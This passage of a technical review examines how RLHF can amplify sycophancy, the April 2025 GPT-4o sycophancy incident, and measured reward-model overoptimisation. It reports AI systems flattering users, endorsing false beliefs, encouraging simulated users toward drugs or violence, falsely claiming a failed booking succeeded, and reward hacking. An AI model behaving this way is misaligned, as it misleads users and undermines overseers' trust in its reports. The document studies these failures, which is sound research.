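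Under strong optimisation the highest-scoring responses dominate, which can reverse training's effect on agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few excellent corrections eventually outweigh a general preference for agreement. A few persuasive agreeing answers can likewise outweigh a general preference for correction. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1 and most agreeing answers score 0, but one agreeing answer in a hundred is very persuasive and scores 3. Starting from 20%, agreement falls to 10% at β = 1 but rises to 88% under the stronger optimisation of β = 0.25. A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

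Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but it weights each response by a power of its rank instead of by exp(r̂/β). The behaviour's rate changes by N·Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. Only the order of the scores matters, so if every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, even by a small margin, picking the best of five samples raises agreement from 20% to 67%.

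### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

The comparisons that bear most directly on the reward gap are mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues summarise annotators' choices on such pairs in a mixed-pair bias statistic,

B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))],

where y₁ is a random agreeing response and y₀ a random correcting one, both from the reference policy. If annotators choose the agreeing response 73% of the time in every mixed pair, B is 1.

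If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward class is unrestricted and the data are unlimited, then the fitted reward reproduces every choice probability. The log-odds for each pair therefore equal the difference between the two fitted rewards, and averaging over mixed pairs gives B(x) = Δ(x). So under weak optimisation, the labels on mixed pairs determine whether sycophancy rises or falls.

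The statistic is specific to a prompt, so it can be positive both for a user who thinks a vaccine is dangerous and for one who thinks the same vaccine can never cause side effects. A reward model trained on a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of every question can still learn to reward agreement.

B averages log-odds rather than votes, so it can be negative even when annotators choose agreement most of the time. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but B is −0.09, and very weak optimisation (β above about 10) reduces agreement. At β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 25%, because training has nearly eliminated the bad answers and kept the mildly popular ones. Singhal and colleagues used a much lower β, 0.04, in their length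 experiments. B is a useful summary of the labels, but in practice it may not predict whether training increases or reduces agreement.

Even the link between B and Δ can fail if the preference model is false. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting answers, c and d. Annotators prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. On mixed pairs the labels favour agreement (B = 0.32), mostly because annotators prefer b to d so strongly, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward slightly favours correction (Δ = −0.07).

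A further theorem limits how far the two can diverge. If the fitted model's predictions on mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, and all the real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

Δ(x) ≥ B(x) − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

With an average error of 5 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a B above 0.56 guarantees a reward that favours agreement. A B of 0.56 corresponds to choosing the agreeing answer about 64% of the time in every mixed pair. If probabilities can range from 1% to 99%, B would have to exceed 5.05, but its maximum is then 4.6, so the theorem gives no information.

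### How strongly annotators favour agreement

Sharma and colleagues looked for this bias in the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict which response the annotator had chosen. The regression was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though it did not always rank first. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

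No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. In the earlier example, that difference would raise agreement from 20% to 29% at β = 0.5, and to 74% at β = 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared truthful replies with persuasive false replies that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the false reply to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by selecting each persuasive reply from 4,096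 samples.

Optimising against the same reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made one model less likely to repeat a user's mistake, but the reinforcement learning used to train Claude 2 made it more likely to do so. The covariance identity allows both outcomes because the covariance depends on the reference policy and the prompts as well as the reward.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) present the strongest challenge to the biased-label explanation. They argue that earlier work counted too much appropriate agreement as sycophancy. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response endorsed it. The last column below covers only invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

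| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. They think this undermines the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. But strong optimisation can amplify even a weak preference, as it does for length, so the validity of the claims matters more than the size of the preference. A reward model might learn only the appropriate part of the preference if it could tell valid claims from invalid ones, but otherwise it would learn to favour agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge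 this risk but did not train models on the data to find out which happens.

Most sycophancy may also begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks several model families through training and finds that emotional validation and reluctance to be direct jump during supervised fine-tuning, while preference training raises sycophancy modestly or not at all. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds that post-training as a whole makes models give up a stated answer when the user objects. These results are compatible with the covariance identity, which describes only the change from the reference policy. If supervised fine-tuning raises agreement from 1% to 20%, the same biased reward will then add many more percentage points of agreement at moderate β.

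### Testing the prediction on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. Their prompts, taken from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, were mainly trivia questions and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user objected to the model's previous answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

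For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing the model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

The reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40% they gave agreement a higher average reward. This rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an answer. Every prompt in the test put pressure on the model, so the rate does not estimate how often users encounter sycophancy.

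The next experiment applied best-of-N selection to a different language model, with the prompts split by the sign of the gap. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, the test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before. That comparison pooled all the prompts, so it doesn't test whether the gap predicts on which prompts sycophancy increases.

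Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style may explain part of the gap. An instruction to support the user could produce warmer or more confident answers, and they did not control for length or tone. A few prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one, the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue.

### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the weight of agreeing responses by exp(−λ/β), so training now multiplies the odds of agreement by (m₁/m₀)·exp(−λ/β). Agreement stays at its original rate when this factor is 1, which gives

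λ = max(0, β·log(m₁/m₀)).

The penalty is zero if training would not have increased agreement. In the 20% example it is 1, the extra reward given for agreement. The penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference policy does. It therefore reduces the objective that RLHF maximises by as little as possible under that constraint.

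The correction preserves the reference policy's rate of agreement, including any sycophancy from supervised fine-tuning. It also leaves the proportions among agreeing answers the same as under ordinary training. In the earlier example with rare persuasive falsehoods, a penalty of 0.85 at β = 0.25 returns agreement to 20%, but nearly all the agreeing answers are persuasive ones, which made up only 1% of them before training.

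Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement constant on average over prompts with false beliefs. Agreement can then rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Either version needs a way to detect agreement and to tell when the user's belief is false. If developers applied the penalty to every prompt, they would also punish agreement with users who are right, as happened when Fein and colleagues removed the agreement direction from a reward model's activations. Implied agreement is also hard to detect, because a response can endorse a belief just by leaving out the objections to it.

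Small detection errors matter under strong optimisation. Suppose the detector in the 20% example misses one agreeing answer in ten. With λ = 1, agreement rises to 29% at β = 0.5 and above 99% at β = 0.1, where the detector misses almost all of it. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a noisy detector could exploit its errors in this way.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the minimal penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar correction in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to detect sycophancy, and subtracted its score from the reward. Best-of-N selection with the corrected reward produced less sycophantic answers. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder corrections do. The theory also assumes unlimited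 data and exact optimisation, and Shapira and colleagues note that errors in either could alter the predicted effect.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI judges, which would avoid annotators' biases. But a judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values they had selected as likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with each rubric, and again with a rubric for the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement was higher with the original rubric for all 20 values, by 3 percentage points on average. For 20 values chosen at random, it was higher with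 the original rubric in some cases and with the opposite rubric in others.

### Feedback from the person who asked

Annotators may favour agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason should be strongest when users judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that RLHF produces more sycophancy when users rate these answers than when independent annotators do. In the data of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the preference for agreement on invalid moral claims is largest in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

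In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rewarded the model for supporting them, and within a few rounds it learned to encourage them. In another setting, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded.

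These results persisted in the therapy setting when only 2% of users rewarded harmful validation. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with everyone else. In terms of the covariance identity, the reward gap was positive on those users' prompts even though it could be negative on average. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little or no deterioration. Vulnerable users were easy to identify in the simulation because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The simulation therefore doesn't show how easily a deployed model would identify such users.

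### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed the release the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

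The April 2025 GPT-4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests also seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

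The A/B tests gave weaker evidence than they appeared to. In such tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model trained on those ratings will do well on the same ratings in an A/B test. Held-out comparisons from biased annotators have the same weakness.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B tests preferred the version OpenAI called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said this team had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI itself says that its hands-on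 testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

The two accounts also differ on the version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI described that version's responses as "more balanced". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version, from late March, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

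OpenAI then said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also changed the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to a passage from the system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. This resembles the agreement penalty, although the scores may not separate true beliefs from false ones as the theorem requires.

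### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI knows firsthand which changes it made, which tests it ran and why it launched the update, but its explanation of what caused the sycophancy is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part", and it believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

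OpenAI had been less guarded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that teams at OpenAI found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. None of these accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct way to measure the signal's contribution.

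The covariance identity shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could fail together. Under weak optimisation, the direction of change depends on the total reward gap, which is the sum of the gaps from the separate reward signals. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward is 1 point lower for agreeing with a false belief than for correcting it, and each of three changes adds 0.4 in favour of agreement. The reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and β = 0.5.

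| Training | Total reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −1.0 | 3% |
| With one change | −0.6 | 7% |
| With two changes | −0.2 | 14% |
| With all three | +0.2 | 27% |

Training still reduces sycophancy with any one of the changes, but increases it with all three. A developer who measured agreement could have seen the trend after the first change, but OpenAI's launch process included no such test.

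Memory may increase agreement with the user without acting through the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question and tested 14 models without retraining them. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use may differ. The covariance identity does not cover this effect because it compares two policies on the same prompt, and memory changes the prompt.

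The incident fits the theory best in where its feedback came from. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, as in the author-coupling conjecture, and OpenAI says such ratings can favour agreeable responses. The model's behaviour also changed in the direction the theory predicts for a reward that favours agreement.

Several of the theorems' assumptions do not hold, however. A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two, so the mixed-pair statistic doesn't directly apply. The link from labels to reward assumes a single reward fitted to comparisons with unlimited data, but OpenAI combined several reward signals. The identity would still hold for a combined reward, but only if training reached the exact optimum for that reward. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief, which does not cover flattery or encouraging someone's anger, though the identity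 would apply to any measure of those. A quantitative test would require the reference policy's rate of such behaviour and the reward gap on the same prompts, and OpenAI has published neither in its accounts of the incident.

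## Measured loss from optimising a learned reward too far

Researchers measure overoptimisation in experiments where they define the true reward themselves. They train a policy on a proxy reward and track how its behaviour scores on both rewards as optimisation gets stronger.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed, hand-written proxy rewards in simulators of motorway traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, others replaced it with a different measure, and one measured traffic over too small an area. Larger networks usually obtained more proxy reward, but on five of the nine proxies they obtained less true reward. On four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain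 size.

In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let a self-driving car merge from the slip road, which slowed the cars behind it a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it merged, so the many cars on the main road drove faster and raised the average speed, but the passengers on the slip road never arrived.

Pan and colleagues checked whether the proxies were simply bad by measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of the same policy, both early in training and at its highest proxy reward. The correlation was positive, and usually strong, in every environment they tested except the merging task. In the COVID simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions before infections were visible, which kept hospital use and average restrictions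 low but would have been unpopular.

Such a correlation describes how the two rewards vary together between runs of one policy, so it does not predict the true reward of a different policy that a larger network might find. The finding is compatible with the earlier result that true reward rises along the path of KL-penalised optima as long as the correlation under the current policy is positive, because that result concerns small reweightings of what a policy already does.

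### The gold-model design

In RLHF the proxy is learned, not written by hand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures overoptimisation of a learned proxy. Using human annotators would have required too many labels, so the study replaced them with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. This model, called the gold model, was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model.

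The researchers scored pairs of responses with the gold model and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N selection, and tracked the gold score. The design deliberately makes realizability doubtful. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxies to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

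Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and plotted later scores against d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Setting the slope of the gold score to zero gives the position of its peak.

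| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which all gains are gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

If the formulas hold far enough past the peak, best-of-N loses all its gains in gold score at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000. The KL for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this extended the range from a KL of about 5.9 to about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope is infinite there.

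PPO moved much further from the starting policy in KL divergence than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Their gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, and adding one only acted like stopping training earlier.

Larger proxies were more robust. As the number of parameters grew, b fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically, while a barely changed for reinforcement learning. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score, but the changes in a and b followed no simple formula. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A policy with 6 billion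 parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. The expected gold score then rises linearly with the proxy score, at a rate equal to the gold score's variance divided by the proxy score's variance. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the expected gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. The proxy overstates progress, but the expected gold score never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

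### Later measurements

The formula that describes this loss in reinforcement learning also describes it in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better instead of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

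Gao and colleagues also predicted that collecting new labels in k rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k if a and b stayed the same in each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

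In a gold-model experiment, the same model supplies the labels and measures the result. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used separate models for these tasks in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on grades from GPT-4o mini, which checked each answer against a written rubric. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, Claude's grades peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's grades had fallen 21.5 percentage points from their peak by step 600.

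A constant bias in Claude's grading could not have produced a peak, though a bias that grew as the answers changed style could have. The researchers also tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's items at each training step, so that no single item always earned a reward. This reduced the fall on science questions to 18.0 and 16.4 points respectively, but changed the peak very little.

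### A law for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues left open how the attainable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min{log M, K}.

They derive the law from a simplified model in which RLHF amounts to choosing from a list. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. A given response suits a given prompt with probability p. The dataset records which response won in each of M pairs, and whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. A base policy chooses among suitable responses without any information about reward, so it earns μ on average. An informed policy sees the comparisons before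 it chooses, and its expected KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Its gain, meaning its average reward minus μ, then satisfies

gain ≤ s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain once using K and once using M. For the KL budget, it considers the joint distribution of rewards, data and chosen response under each policy. The two distributions differ only in how the policy chooses, so the KL divergence between them is at most K. A standard inequality then applies: the average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the other. Take f to be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some positive number t. Under the base policy this reward is an ordinary normal draw, for which the logarithm is at most t²s²/2. So

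t·gain ≤ K + t²s²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/s to minimise the right-hand side gives gain ≤ s·√(2K). This explains why the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments at first rises roughly in proportion to √KL.

For the data, the proof starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Let Z be the highest reward above μ among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none is above μ. The gain cannot exceed the average of Z. At most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt on average, and adding up their contributions gives

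E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²s²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²s²/2).

The exponential function is convex, so e^(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)]. Taking logarithms gives t·E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²s²/2. This has the same form as the inequality for the KL budget, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the gain is also at most s·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues then show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They rank about √(2M) responses completely by comparing every pair, which takes at most M comparisons. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and picks the highest-ranked. For large K and p√(2M), its gain approaches s·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √(2M) is half of log(2M), the ceiling is at most about √2 times this gain. The same law holds when the labels have Bradley-Terry noise, because the share of comparisons each response wins still ranks the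 responses well enough.

The logarithm makes additional data worth very little. The most favourable case is p = 1, where every response suits every prompt.

| Comparisons M | Ceiling on the gain | KL budget needed to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9s | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4s | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.5s | 21.4 |

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the ceiling only about 1.4-fold. Raising it another 1.4-fold would take about 1.1 trillion comparisons.

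Aouad and colleagues advise developers to set K close to log(pM), but their theory is less precise about the best K than about the gain. With a million comparisons and p = 1, the policy they construct stops improving when K reaches about 7.3, while the upper bound keeps rising until K reaches 14.5. In best-of-N selection, these values of K correspond to about 3,800 and 5.4 million samples.

The law also describes a limit on the gain in true reward, but not the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. In the proof, the proxy is each response's expected true reward given the data. Maximising this proxy under a larger KL budget never lowers true reward on average, so the gain levels off. True reward falls only if the reward model systematically overrates some responses, and the theory does not explain how training produces such a model.

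### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold reward model, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a small Qwen3 model, paired them to make 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N selection reached at any N and fitted the curve a + b·√(log M) to these peaks.

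With noiseless labels, the curve explained 97–99% of the variance (R²) for all three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. Replacing best-of-N with the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, computed on the sampled responses, barely changed the results. With Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

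This is strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons falls off quickly in this setting, but much weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in log M, without the root, had an R² of 0.990 for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) deviates from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

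The agreement also doesn't show that the mechanism in the proof produced the curve. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, a comparison would reveal only that the winner had beaten one other response. Winners of such pairs average 0.56s above the mean, and adding pairs would not raise the attainable gain above that. Nor would the comparisons help predict the rewards of the new responses on which the researchers tested the proxies. The measured growth must therefore come from what the proxies learned about features that responses share, as in Zhu and colleagues' linear model, which the proof leaves out. The parameter p is meant to represent such generalisation loosely, but the experiment doesn't measure p. More comparisons also meant more prompts, so the curve may partly reflect a wider range of topics.

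Whether the rewards are normally distributed seems to matter less. In four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values, but the law still fitted well. They did not train any policies, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

The biggest limitation of all gold-model experiments is that they define the gold model's preferences as the truth, so their labels cannot be biased towards agreement or length, as human labels can. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their own work. The selection model can illustrate the effect of such bias. If the reward behind the annotators' choices and the true reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the gain in true reward is ρ times the gain in the annotators' reward, each measured in its own standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5, the true reward gains half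 as many standard deviations as the annotators' reward. With a negative ρ, more comparisons and a larger KL budget make the policy worse.

### Whether overoptimisation is inevitable

Researchers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". They argue that a reward model compresses many human values into one number, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can receive the same score, and strong optimisation then finds whichever is easier to produce. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) instead treat divergence as "an empirical possibility to measure, not an inevitable consequence of stronger optimization".

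The evidence favours Ulurmak and Kurban. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no damage as networks grew. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less, but they survived so much longer that their game score, the true reward, went up. Wahi (2026) gives a simpler case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If a proxy overrates every response by the same amount, its scores are wrong but it still ranks the responses correctly, so best-of-N selection with it never reduces true reward on average. True reward can also stay the same while the proxy score rises. Wahi reports a prompt change that raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's favoured vocabulary, without changing how precisely the system identified defects.

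Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem on the "inevitability of reward hacking" for best-of-N and similar methods. Despite its name, the theorem allows true reward to rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rules out only curves that turn more than once, and even this is too strong. Suppose that true reward depends on the proxy score as follows:

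| Rank by proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 0 |
| Next 40% | 1 |
| Next 9.9% | 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 |

Under best-of-N selection, the average true reward rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45, and then climbs to 0.99 at N = 5,000. This reward meets the theorem's conditions, but the curve changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

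*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that whether a proxy is hackable doesn't determine whether training produces a good or bad policy. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues that nearly every proxy is hackable therefore doesn't show that bad outcomes are inevitable, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. The theorem's exception for finite sets of policies is slightly narrower than Skalse and colleagues stated. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the policies' average behaviours do not all lie on one line. For example, if the only policies are always giving A, always giving B and an even mixture of the two, any non-trivial unhackable proxy must rank them exactly as the true reward does.

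A developer with access to a more reliable but expensive judge can measure the curve for a particular proxy. Khalaf and colleagues score a sample of responses with both the proxy and the judge, then use the scores to calculate the N at which the judge's average score peaks. This requires no further training, because best-of-N selection depends only on how the proxy ranks the reference policy's responses. In a simulation, their proxy agreed with the true reward except among its top-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the proxy score rose, and best-of-N selection still overoptimised it. A sample must therefore be large enough to include many of the highest-scoring responses. Even then, it provides no information about responses that the reference policy almost never gives but reinforcement learning could make common.

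## What the KL penalty guarantees and where it fails

An example in the appendix of *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how much the KL penalty protects true reward when the proxy is misspecified. In it, a prompt has three possible responses, here called A, B and C, and the proxy reward is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious feature.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
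|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward. Because C is so rare, a developer who sampled from the reference policy would still find a correlation of 0.88 between proxy and true reward. The paper shows that true reward ends up below its starting level once β is small enough. Its numbers are sufficient to calculate the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem at any β:

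| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
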